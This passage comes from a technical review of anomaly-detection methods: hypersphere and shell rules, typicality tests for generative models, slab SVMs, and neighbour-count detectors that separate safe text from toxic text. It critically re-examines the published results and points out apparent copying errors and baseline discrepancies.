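The sensitivity experiments in the same paper cast doubt on the small gains. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods with several values of the percentile $\nu$. In DO2HSC, $\nu$ affects the encoder through the loss, but in DOHSC it only sets the outer radius $r$ after training. DOHSC's anomaly score is $d^2-r^2$, and subtracting the same $r^2$ from every $d^2$ doesn't change the ranking, so its AUROC should be the same for every $\nu$, apart from random variation between runs.

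The effect of the second radius varies a lot. The table shows the results with class 0 treated as the normal class. The first column of numbers gives the lowest and highest mean AUROC for DOHSC over five values of $\nu$.

| Dataset | DOHSC, range over $\nu$ | DOHSC, $\nu=0.01$ | DO2HSC, $\nu=0.01$ | DO2HSC, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COX2 | 0.523–0.626 | 0.626 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| ER_MD | 0.514–0.750 | 0.662 | 0.623 | 0.687 |
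| MUTAG | 0.779–0.882 | 0.882 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| DD | 0.633–0.708 | 0.708 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| IMDB-Binary | 0.677–0.723 | 0.716 | 0.641 | 0.755 |

On all five datasets, the unexplained variation in DOHSC is larger than the gain in the main results. On DD, the mean rises from 0.635 at $\nu=0.005$ to 0.708 at $\nu=0.01$, a difference of more than five standard errors. Different random seeds are unlikely to explain a change that large, so some other setting probably changed too. On ER_MD, DOHSC reaches 0.750 at $\nu=0.1$, which beats DO2HSC's best result at any $\nu$.

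The ER_MD entries for DOHSC at $\nu=0.005$ and $\nu=0.5$ are identical, with a mean of 0.6265 and a standard deviation of 0.1442. This looks like a copying error. Running the same code twice with the same seeds would also produce identical entries, but then it would be odd that the other entries differ.

The main results also don't match the stated settings. Zhang and colleagues give $\nu=0.01$ for the graph experiments, but the 0.687 for ER_MD comes from $\nu=0.05$. The main result for IMDB-Binary is 0.755, but the best value in the sensitivity results is 0.659. DOHSC scores 0.716 on the same class in the main results and 0.661 in the experiment on equal spread, so the apparent gain from the second radius is either 0.039 or 0.094.

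If both methods use $\nu=0.01$ and the values come from the sensitivity experiments, DO2HSC is ahead of DOHSC on three datasets and behind on two, and its average over the five is 0.012 lower. A median gain of 0.014 is too small to rely on when the reference method's scores vary by 0.05 or more for no known reason. This doesn't show that the second radius is useless, and the errors may have innocent causes, such as results from different versions of the code.

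For the image and table results, Zhang and colleagues chose $\nu$ from eight values but don't explain how. If they used the AUROC or F1 score on the test set, the choice would have favoured DO2HSC, because $\nu$ affects its training as well as its threshold.

### The comparison missing from ResAD++

Yao and colleagues test the shell loss in their industrial detector, ResAD++, by switching it on and off together with the network it trains. They separately remove the term for labelled anomalies. They don't report removing only the half of the shell loss that enforces the inner radius, which would have given a second test of what that radius adds.

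The table gives the image-level AUROC from these experiments. VisA is another collection of product photographs. The detector was trained on one collection and tested on the other, with four reference photographs of each new object.

| Training | Tested on MVTecAD | Tested on VisA |
|---|---|---|
| No shell loss | 0.822 | 0.849 |
| Shell loss alone | 0.780 | 0.774 |
| Shell loss and anomaly term | 0.893 | 0.855 |

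The shell loss alone made detection worse on both collections, which fits the earlier concern about mapping everything into the shell. With the anomaly term added, the AUROC was 0.071 higher than without any shell loss on MVTecAD, but only 0.006 higher on VisA. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the 0.006 difference could be noise.

ResAD++ also did better than its predecessor, ResAD. With four reference photographs, the average AUROC over eight datasets rose from 0.848 to 0.859. But Yao and colleagues changed the loss, the density model's training and the anomaly score at the same time, and added a step that makes test features resemble the training features. So we can't attribute the improvement to the second radius, and a one-sided loss might have done just as well.

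### Reference values from other studies

Results from other studies also raise questions about the graph baselines in the DO2HSC paper. GLocalKD trains one graph network to imitate another on normal graphs and flags graphs on which the two disagree. The DO2HSC paper reports AUROCs of 0.195 and 0.220 for GLocalKD on the two classes of DD, while the survey *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) lists 0.801 for the same method and dataset.

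Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of 0.195 into 0.805, which is very close to the survey's figure. A score with the wrong sign would explain the difference, although the two sources may also have split the data differently. If the survey's value is right, GLocalKD does better on DD than DO2HSC, which reaches 0.732 and 0.765. On COX2, the survey lists 0.714 for a detector called SIGNET, above both of DO2HSC's results. But DO2HSC is well ahead of the survey's figures on IMDB-Binary and COLLAB.

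Neither of the two largest re-evaluations here includes DO2HSC or DOHSC, although an independent rerun of both methods would be more useful than comparing figures across papers. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced UB-GOLD, a shared test bench with 12 graph detectors. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), Lu and Yan reran those 12 detectors and nine more recent ones.

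Lu and Yan measured how much detectors gain when researchers use the test labels to choose which stage of training to report. They saved each network's state throughout training and compared the final state with the one that had the best test AUROC. For the 12 UB-GOLD detectors, picking the best state raised the mean AUROC over nine datasets by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.062). Roughly half of this gain came from choosing the state and reporting its score on the same graphs.

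They also inspected 14 other code bases and found that eight used test labels to choose either the training stage or the settings. Zhang and colleagues state that they report the final result of training for graphs, so their graph results may not be affected by selection of the training stage. The 0.051 figure is still a useful comparison because it is more than three times the median gain from the second radius. Their source code is public, so other researchers could rerun both methods with fixed settings.

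A rerun should also check what the detectors respond to. Lu and Yan built artificial anomalies with altered structure but the same graph sizes as the normal data. Most of the UB-GOLD detectors missed many of these changes, even though simple counts of small subgraphs revealed them. A high AUROC on a benchmark can therefore come from easy differences between two classes, such as size, and this could be true of DO2HSC's results too.

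### Counting the novel inputs inside the inner radius

The benchmarks use other classes from the same dataset as novel inputs. They leave out blank and noisy images, which are more likely to produce weak features, so they may understate how much an inner radius could help in practice.

The results also don't show how many misses lay inside the inner radius. In the COX2 and MUTAG pictures mentioned earlier, DO2HSC accepts fewer anomalies near the centre than DOHSC. But the COX2 picture shows class 1, where the mean AUROC rose only from 0.681 to 0.692, so a clear example in a picture evidently doesn't show how common such misses are.

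Counting them would be straightforward. Take an encoder trained with the one-ball loss and set a ball rule's threshold $R$ from held-out normal inputs, with 5% false alarms. Then set up a shell rule for the same encoder with 1% of false alarms inside the inner radius and 4% outside the outer one. The outer radius moves out from $R$ to a slightly larger $R'$. Let $A$ be the share of novel inputs inside the inner radius and $B$ the share between $R$ and $R'$. The shell rule catches the first group and loses the second, so

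$$\text{change in detection rate} = A-B.$$

Repeating the measurement on an encoder trained with the shell loss would separate the effect of training from the effect of the decision rule, which the published comparison combines. If the shell-trained encoder does better even with an ordinary ball rule, the improvement comes from training. If both rules perform equally well on each encoder, the inner radius adds nothing when deciding which inputs to flag. Both encoders should start from the same weights and train for the same length of time, and the experimenter should fix $\nu$ before looking at any novel inputs.

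CIFAR-10 is large enough for this. For each normal class, its test set has 1,000 normal images and 9,000 novel ones, so 1% of the novel images is 90. The experimenter could set the radii using held-out training images, and add blank and noisy images as a separate group. Most of the graph datasets are too small. With class 1 of COX2 as normal, only about 20 normal graphs remain for testing, too few to locate the innermost 1% of the distances.

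## Typicality tests and slabs: the same two-sided idea on other quantities

A two-sided rule can use any number that may come out too high or too low for an unfamiliar input. The best-studied alternative to distance is probability density. Deep generative models estimate the density of their training data, so an operator can compute the log-density of a new image and flag it if the value is too low. This one-sided rule is known to fail. Glow, a normalizing flow trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10, gives a higher density to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, than to CIFAR-10 itself, even though images sampled from the model never look like house numbers.

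Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspect that the house numbers lie where the density is high but the volume is so small that the model almost never samples there. The middle of the ball can be empty for the same reason. Their test therefore flags images whose log-density is far from the average in either direction.

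### From the typical set to a shell

The entropy $H$ of a density $p$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over inputs drawn from $p$. A sequence of $N$ independent inputs belongs to the typical set if

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N -\log p(x_n)\;-\;H\right|\le\epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. As $N$ grows, the average converges to $H$, so almost every long sequence of samples is typical. The most probable sequence need not be. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical one has about 100 tails.

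A standard Gaussian in many dimensions behaves similarly even for a single input, because its log-density is a sum over $d$ independent coordinates. For one sample $z$,

$$-\log p(z)=\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac{\|z\|^2}{2},\qquad H=\frac d2\log 2\pi+\frac d2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $\tfrac12(\|z\|^2-d)$, so the test accepts $z$ if

$$\big|\,\|z\|^2-d\,\big|\le 2\epsilon.$$

This is a shell rule. With $d=100$ and $\epsilon=14$, the squared distance must lie between 72 and 128, so the shell has radii of 8.49 and 11.31 and accepts about 95% of samples. The rule is symmetric in the squared distance, so it scores the centre the same as a point 14.1 away. With the DO2HSC score, the point that scores the same as the centre is about 20 away.

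### Testing batches of images

The test compares the average $-\log p$ of a batch of $M$ inputs with $H$. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate $H$ from the training images. They then draw 50 batches of size $M$, with replacement, from held-out normal images and set the threshold at the 99% quantile of the batches' deviations from $H$. Estimating $H$ from the model's own samples usually worked no better and sometimes worked much worse.

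The table shows the share of novel batches that the test flagged. PixelCNN is a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, and NotMNIST contains letters in varied typefaces.

| Model and normal data | Novel data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
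| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 5%, against a target of 1%. Fifty resampled batches are too few to estimate a 99% quantile precisely, which may explain part of the excess.

Larger batches help because the average of $M$ log-densities varies less than a single one by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so the accepted range for 25 images is about 3.5 times narrower than for two. This helps an operator checking whether a whole batch comes from a new source, but not one who has to judge a single image.

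The batch test also isn't a shell rule, because for a Gaussian it compares the batch's *mean* squared distance with $d$. In 100 dimensions, a batch with one input at the centre and another at a squared distance of 200 has a mean squared distance of exactly 100 and passes, although each input would fail on its own.

PixelCNN fails on NotMNIST for a different reason. Its log-densities for clothing and letters overlap almost completely, so a larger batch doesn't help the test tell them apart. Glow had the same problem when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and tested it on CIFAR-10. The average log-density of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of held-out portraits. The choice of model also matters, since a variational autoencoder (VAE), another type of generative model, flagged 99% of the NotMNIST pairs that PixelCNN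 missed.

Glow also allows a literal shell rule. It converts each image $x$ into a vector $z$ of the same dimension, and training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues tested how far $\|z\|$ was from $\sqrt d$, using the same batch procedure. On the Fashion-MNIST model, this rule flagged 96% of NotMNIST pairs, where the log-density test flagged 8%. But it missed every batch of MNIST digits, even with 25 images. The two tests differ because

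$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term measures how much the network stretches volume around the image. The distance to the centre does not include this term, so a shell rule and a typicality test can disagree completely on the same model.

### Testing one image at a time

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, scored single images by how far their log-density was from the median for normal images. Using models that predict pixels in sequence, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.76 over six pairs of datasets, compared with 0.39 for the one-sided rule.

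So the second threshold helps a good deal, but Wang and colleagues doubt that typicality justifies it for single images. They point out that one input's log-density is guaranteed to be close to the average only under special conditions, such as independent components, which photographs don't meet. A flow could in principle turn the pixels into independent Gaussian coordinates, where the guarantee would hold. But it would have to learn the distribution very accurately, which may be much harder than generating plausible pictures.

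The two-sided test remains valid without a guarantee, since thresholds from held-out images still control its false alarms. It has less power to detect novel images, though, because widely spread log-densities for normal images require a wide accepted range. Whether the remaining power is useful is an empirical question.

Wang and colleagues propose a test that asks less of the model. It predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it, subtracts the prediction and divides the error by its usual size. For normal images and a perfect predictor, these residuals are white noise, meaning that they have equal variance and no correlation with each other. For a novel image, the predictor leaves more structure behind. The test measures this with the Box–Pierce statistic,

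$$Q=d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the estimated correlation between residuals $l$ places apart, and flags images with a large $Q$. Wang and colleagues keep only the values of $l$ that link vertically aligned pixels, because the other correlations mostly add noise.

They also construct an outlier by drawing two residuals at random from a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ and repeating the pair throughout the sequence. The Gaussian typicality test misses it because the mean square is exactly 1, but the white-noise test detects a perfect correlation between residuals two places apart.

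These are the AUROC values for single images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Normal / novel data | One-sided density | Two-sided density | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
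| TinyImageNet / SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

In the first row, adding the second threshold lowered the score by 0.11. Portraits mostly have a lower density than CIFAR-10 images under this model, so the one-sided rule already had its threshold on the correct side.

The white-noise test did better on average, but it worked about as well with a simple linear predictor as with the deep models. With SVHN as the novel data, the linear version's AUROC was at least 0.95 on all three normal datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the datasets in these benchmarks differ largely in low-level texture, so the results reveal little about whether a detector recognises unfamiliar *content*. They built a harder benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as normal and the non-overlapping CIFAR-100 classes as novel. There, the white-noise test with the deep pixel-by-pixel model reached only 0.58, about the same as the two-sided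 density test. A version that fitted the linear predictor to a VAE's reconstruction errors reached 0.84. On synthetic images with smaller differences in content, no test was consistently best.

The literal shell rule has similarly uneven results on single images. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, applied it to Glow's vectors and found a mean AUROC of 0.80 over 11 novel sets with CIFAR-10 as normal, and 0.89 over ten sets with TinyImageNet as normal. But it did hardly better than guessing, at 0.51 and 0.52, on one type of adversarial image, altered very slightly to fool a classifier.

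Osada and colleagues traced this to reducing a whole vector to its length. They split the 3,072 coordinates into two groups and found that the altered images deviated from normal ones in both, but the deviations cancelled in the total. A more extreme example is a vector with one coordinate at 10 and 99 at zero. Its length is typical of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian sample, although a coordinate ten standard deviations from its mean is practically impossible. Their own detector compares an image with the flow's numerical reconstruction of it and adds a penalty for atypical lengths. It averaged 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two collections of novel sets.

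### When the second threshold is worth having

These experiments don't show when a two-sided test is the right one, because that depends on how novel inputs are distributed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all detectors with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the fewest misses flags the inputs with the largest likelihood ratio. This ratio is an input's density under the novel distribution divided by its density under the normal one.

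Let normal features follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Suppose novel features have the same mean but a standard deviation of $s$ in every direction. At distance $r$ from the centre, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$-d\log s+\frac12\left(1-\frac1{s^2}\right)r^2.$$

If $s$ exceeds 1, this grows with $r$, so the ball rule is optimal. If $s$ is below 1, it falls with $r$, and the optimal detector flags only inputs that are too *close* to the centre. The normal data form the same thin layer in both cases, so the layer alone can't justify a shell.

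A shell is optimal when both kinds of novel input occur. Let a share $w$ of them have standard deviation $a<1$ and the rest $b>1$. The likelihood ratio is then

$$w\,a^{-d}e^{-\frac12\left(\frac1{a^2}-1\right)r^2}+(1-w)\,b^{-d}e^{\frac12\left(1-\frac1{b^2}\right)r^2}.$$

The first term decreases as $r^2$ grows, and the second increases. Both are convex, so their sum stays below a threshold only on a single interval of $r^2$, and the accepted region is a shell.

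The best radii depend strongly on $w$. For the two groups in the earlier 100-dimensional example, with variances of 0.8 and 1.2, and a 5% false-alarm rate, we calculate optimal radii of about 8.66 and 11.44 if the groups are equally common. The detector then flags 2.9% of normal inputs for falling inside the inner radius and 2.1% for falling outside the outer one. If only 1% of novel inputs are of the tighter kind, the inner radius shrinks to about 6.5. Almost no normal inputs or tighter novel ones lie that close to the centre, so the optimal detector is effectively a ball rule.

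### Whether coordinates can decide what is normal

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that applies even with unlimited data and an exact density model. It rests on the change-of-variables formula. An invertible map $f$ changes the density at $x$ to

$$p_{\text{new}}\big(f(x)\big)=\frac{p(x)}{\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|},$$

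so the density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. But the map loses no information. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that an ideal detector should give the same verdict before and after it. They then use three constructions to show that density rules don't.

The first transformation spreads the data evenly over a cube. In one dimension, the cumulative distribution function does this by replacing each value with the share of the data below it. The density is then 1 everywhere in the cube, so a density rule can't rank any input there above another, and the typicality test accepts them all.

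For the second, someone can assign almost any positive score to each input, then stretch a single coordinate so that each input's new density equals its score. They could therefore give the lowest density to a group of ordinary inputs.

In two or more dimensions, the third construction swaps any two points without changing the overall distribution. It maps a small region around them to one with uniform density, rotates that region half a turn about the points' midpoint, and then reverses the first map. The rotation fades out towards the edge and preserves volume, so it keeps the density uniform.

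This last construction is the most troubling for a shell rule. If an encoder produces standard Gaussian features, such a map could swap an input at distance 10 with the one at the centre. The features would still be exactly Gaussian, with the same histogram of distances. Checking that histogram can show that the middle is empty of normal data, but not that unfamiliar inputs would land there.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that needs no contrived map. Most pixels in an image are nearly black and spread over 1,000 unit cubes of colour space. About one in 1,001 is white and falls within a single cube, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also within one cube. White and black pixels both have a density of about 0.001, while the grey ones have 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels, but density and typicality rules both flag only the grey. (The paper prints the white share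 as $1001^{-3}$. The equal densities it relies on require $1/1001$.)

One reply is that engineers don't design encoders to exchange inputs in this way. Le Lan and Dinh concede that deliberate tampering is rare, but point out that camera settings, film chemistry and image resizing all change the coordinates for reasons unrelated to anomalies. One could also reject their principle, because a designer who trains an encoder on a particular task is choosing which differences should count, and there is no obvious reason why the verdict on an input should stay the same under every invertible change to the resulting features. I find this reply convincing as a defence of learned features, but anyone who makes it accepts the main point, that a good density model doesn't guarantee good detection without an assumption about the representation.

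The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the map divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The ordinary density rule assumes that novel inputs are uniformly distributed, and what counts as uniform changes with the map. To use the ratio, however, someone has to specify the novel distribution. Wang and colleagues tested a ratio that used a general image compressor, such as PNG, in place of that distribution. With CelebA as normal, its AUROC was 0.99 against CIFAR-10 and 1.00 against SVHN. With TinyImageNet as normal, it fell to 0.39 and 0.56.

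### Typicality from gradients

A newer test avoids computing the density itself. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and in doing so they estimate the gradient of the log-density. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine this gradient with the curvature of the log-density in the ratio

$$T(x)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\log p(x)}.$$

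Under mild conditions, the numerator and the denominator have the same average over samples from $p$, so a typical input should have a $T$ near 1. At a peak of the density, the gradient is zero and so is $T$. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions,

$$T(x)=\frac{\|x\|^2}{d\sigma^2},$$

and accepting only values near 1 is once again a shell rule.

In practice, the values of $T$ don't cluster around 1 for every dataset, so Barkley and colleagues fit a smooth density curve to the values for normal inputs and flag a new input if its value has low density on that curve. Unlike a rule with two fixed thresholds, this can also flag an input whose value falls in a gap between the values of two groups of normal inputs. For images, SCOPED does this at two noise levels and keeps the higher anomaly score.

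Over nine pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, SCOPED averaged an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the typicality test on Glow and 0.93 for the best competitors. SCOPED is faster than the closest diffusion-based competitors. It takes about as much computation as four passes through the network, while they need ten. It failed on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.48.

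The theory explains less of this than it seems to, because Barkley and colleagues used one diffusion model, trained on CelebA portraits, for all nine pairings. When house numbers (SVHN) are the normal data, $T$ measures how typical they are *as portraits*, and the argument that normal inputs have a $T$ near 1 no longer applies. Yet the mean AUROC was 0.98 with SVHN as normal and 0.96 with CelebA. The detector evidently works because the values of $T$ differ between datasets, whether or not they measure typicality.

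### Slabs between two parallel planes

Research on support vector machines (SVMs) led separately to a two-sided rule. A one-class SVM computes a score $\langle w,\Phi(x)\rangle$, which measures how far the feature vector $\Phi(x)$ extends along a learned direction $w$, and accepts the input if the score is at least $\rho_1$. The boundary is a plane, and the SVM accepts everything on its far side, including a novel input with a much higher score than any normal one.

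Walter Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-Set machine adds a second plane parallel to the one a linear SVM learns. It is designed for open-set recognition, where inputs can belong to classes that were missing from the training data. The method first trains an ordinary linear SVM to separate a known class from other known classes, then searches for the positions of the two planes. Because it needs those other classes, it isn't a one-class detector.

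Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues (2016), in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine*, removed this requirement. Their method learns the direction and both planes from the normal class alone, and accepts an input if

$$\rho_1\le\langle w,\Phi(x)\rangle\le\rho_2.$$

In their experiments, the settings allowed up to about 10% of training points below the lower plane and 1% above the upper one.

They first tested the slab on printed capital letters, each described by 16 measurements, with one letter as normal and the other 25 as novel. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. With a Gaussian kernel, the median over the 26 letters was 0.07 for the one-class SVM and 0.39 for the slab. With four other kernels, the medians were 0.02 to 0.04 for the one-class SVM and 0.13 to 0.26 for the slab. These are clear gains over a very weak baseline.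 As with DO2HSC, the gains reflect two changes, because the second plane also affects the direction that the method learns.

The second experiment used photographs of 20 kinds of object, with background regions as novel inputs. The coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.07 with a linear kernel but fell from 0.14 to 0.09 with a Gaussian one. For the other three kernels, the published figures are identical to those for the letters, for every method in the table. That looks like a copying error, so only the linear and Gaussian comparisons are usable.

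If normal inputs are standard Gaussian and novel inputs differ only in having mean $\mu$, the likelihood ratio of novel to normal increases with $\mu^\top z$, so a single plane is the optimal boundary. If the novel mean is equally likely to be $\mu$ or $-\mu$, the ratio is proportional to $\cosh(\mu^\top z)$, which increases as $\mu^\top z$ moves away from zero in either direction. The optimal rule then accepts inputs in a slab between two planes.

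A linear slab limits only one direction, $w$, so adding a perpendicular vector of any length leaves the score unchanged. In 100 dimensions, the slab $|z_1|\le1.96$ accepts 95% of standard Gaussian samples, but it also accepts a point with $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1{,}000{,}000$. The slab has infinite volume and contains the centre, so it has neither the outer limit of a ball nor the inner limit of a shell.

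A Gaussian kernel changes the shape of the accepted region. The score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, which falls to zero far from all of them, so a positive lower threshold keeps the region bounded. The upper threshold can cut out the middle of the data, where the score is highest. Fragoso and colleagues got a ring-shaped region this way from 1,500 points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian. The hole rejects normal inputs from the most crowded part of the plane while excluding very little space, since the innermost 5% of points in a two-dimensional Gaussian all lie within 0.32 standard deviations of the mean. Fragoso and colleagues justify the hole by noting that few points fall very close to the mean, but that is because the area there is so small.

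## What distance alone cannot see, with results from language models

Ball and shell rules both miss the earlier example of a vector with one coordinate at 10 and 99 at zero. Its distance from the centre is 10, so a ball rule with its threshold at 11.15 accepts it, as does a shell rule with radii of 8.62 and 11.38. Yet a first coordinate that extreme would occur by chance only about once in $7\times10^{22}$ draws.

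A rule that uses only distance treats all vectors at the same distance from the centre alike. If novel inputs have the same distribution of distances as normal ones, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the rule flags both at the same rate wherever the thresholds are, even if the shell is made thinner.

### Direction

The point $(10,0,\dots,0)$ is suspicious only because we fixed the first axis before seeing the input. A standard Gaussian has the same density at every point at distance 10 from its mean, and every such point is ten standard deviations out along its own direction. If the first feature responds to fur, for example, a value of 10 is informative, and a detector that looks at features one by one can use it.

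Such a detector could flag any input with a coordinate beyond ±3.89, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate in 100 dimensions. It catches $(10,0,\dots,0)$ but misses $(1,1,\dots,1)$, which has the same length. The second vector is just as extreme along the diagonal, since its coordinates add up to 100 and the sum for a normal sample has a standard deviation of 10. The detector misses it because it checks only the coordinate axes, and any test of direction is similarly limited to the directions its designer chose.

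Angular coordinates describe direction more systematically. They replace the 100 features with one length and 99 angles, the first of which is the angle $\theta_1$ between the vector and the first axis:

$$\cos\theta_1=\frac{z_1}{\|z\|}.$$

For Gaussian samples this cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so about 95% of normal inputs have a $\theta_1$ between 79 and 101 degrees. The vector $(10,0,\dots,0)$ has a $\theta_1$ of zero, far outside this range. But the later angles depend on the order of the axes. For the equally extreme vector $(0,\dots,0,10)$, all 99 angles are 90 degrees, the most typical value for the early angles, so a test that flags angles far from 90 degrees would miss it.

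Angles are more useful if the encoder gives normal inputs a common direction. If the cosine between a normal vector and the mean direction is usually between 0.5 and 0.7, and a vector pointing in a random direction has a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.1, the angle separates the two almost perfectly even when their lengths are the same. Dividing every vector by its norm, as in *Mahalanobis++*, makes a detector rely only on direction. It can't detect an input whose vector points the right way but is ten times too long, so a detector that needs both direction and length has to keep the length as a separate number.

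### Unequal spread

Ordinary distance can also miss novel inputs when normal features vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose 10 of 100 independent Gaussian features have a standard deviation of 3 and the other 90 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The squared distance from the centre then has mean 98 and standard deviation 40, almost entirely from the ten wide features. Shifting an input by 3 along one narrow feature moves it ten of that feature's standard deviations but adds only 9 to the squared distance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the ball rule catches about 7% of such inputs.

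Mahalanobis distance corrects for the unequal spread, so the same shift adds $(3/0.3)^2=100$ to a squared distance that normally has mean 100 and standard deviation 14. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector catches more than 99% of the shifted inputs.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't help with $(10,0,\dots,0)$ in the standard Gaussian, where the spread is equal in every direction and it is the same as Euclidean distance. It also becomes less effective as the number of features grows, because it adds up the random variation in all of them. With 1,024 features, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of 45. A shift of five standard deviations along one feature adds only 25, and the detector catches about 14% of such inputs. A test of that one feature would catch nearly all of them, but someone would have to know which feature to test.

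### Several kinds of normal data

In the earlier example with normal vectors near $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, a single ball accepted three novel vectors because its centre lay between the two groups. One circle of radius 0.8 around each group would flag all three. This is why some detectors use one sphere per class. If there are no class labels, a clustering algorithm can supply the groups.

Extra spheres also give novel inputs more places to land, and each sphere can still have an empty middle of its own.

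A nearest-neighbour detector keeps a reference set of normal feature vectors instead of centres, and measures the distance from a new vector to the closest reference vector, or to the $k$-th closest. This works for groups of any shape, as long as the reference set covers those groups.

The nearest-neighbour detector still doesn't solve the problem of the empty middle. With 1,000 reference samples from a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, a new normal sample is typically about 11.5 from its nearest neighbour, but the centre is about 7.9 from its own. The detector therefore rates a novel input at the centre as more familiar than nearly any normal one, just as the ball rule does. It also accepts $(10,0,\dots,0)$, because the Gaussian looks the same from every point at that distance from the centre.

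### Safe and toxic text

Language models test these remedies on data with many directions and many kinds of normal input. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) treat safety as anomaly detection. They fit a detector to safe text and flag text that differs from it. Their encoders are embedding models, networks that give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

For 10,000 safe instructions from the public Alpaca collection, they measured the distance of each 1,024-dimensional embedding from the mean. The embeddings form a shell, with hardly any near the centre. The distribution of distances closely matches that of a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in a quantile-quantile plot.

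Part of the annulus may come from the scale of the vectors. The detector in *Trust The Typical* divides every embedding by its length, although the description of the annulus doesn't mention whether this was done there too. If all vectors have length 1 and their mean is $\mu$, then

$$1-\|\mu\|\;\le\;\|z-\mu\|\;\le\;1+\|\mu\|.$$

When inputs are normalised to unit length and $\|\mu\|=0.3$, no input can be closer to the mean than 0.7, and the root-mean-square distance of the normal inputs is 0.95. The normalisation therefore keeps both normal and novel inputs out of the region around the mean. This can happen even in two dimensions, where unit vectors spread evenly around a circle all lie exactly 1 from their mean.

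The match with the Gaussian is also weak evidence. Distances from the mean of a 1,024-dimensional standard Gaussian follow a nearly bell-shaped curve centred on 32, but unit vectors can't be more than 2 from their mean. So either the plotted embeddings weren't unit vectors or the comparison allowed for a change of scale. If it allowed for a change of scale, any bell-shaped set of distances would have matched well.

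A second experiment suggests that the embeddings are far from a standard Gaussian. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance from the mean separated them with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with 0.944. If the safe embeddings had varied equally in all directions, the two distances would have ranked the texts in the same order. The gap shows how much information about toxicity was in directions where safe text varies little.

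That success depended on which toxic text was tested. In a wider comparison, Mahalanobis distance reached AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.73 on six collections of toxic comments and hate speech. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on five of six collections of harmful requests, and as low as 0.22, so the harmful requests in those five were usually closer to the mean of the safe data than safe ones were. One possible reason is that a short, plainly worded request for something dangerous resembles an ordinary instruction more than many unusual but safe prompts do. A two-sided rule might catch some of these requests, but only if they lie closer to the mean than most safe text does, and an AUROC alone doesn't show whether they do.

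### Counting neighbours

The detector that Ganguly and colleagues propose, called T3, replaces distance with counts of neighbours. It starts from a reference set of safe texts and draws a ball around each one that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in that set. For a new text it calculates four numbers:

- *precision*, which is 1 if the text lies in at least one of these balls and 0 otherwise;
- *density*, the number of these balls that contain it, divided by $k$ times the size of the reference set;
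- *recall*, the share of reference texts inside a ball around the new text that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other *test* texts;
- *coverage*, which is 1 if that second ball contains any reference text and 0 otherwise.

T3 does this with three embedding models, which gives 12 numbers per text. It then fits either a one-class SVM or a mixture of Gaussians to the values for safe text. The fitted model can flag counts that are too high as well as too low, so it could catch a text in an empty middle, which would lie in unusually many balls.

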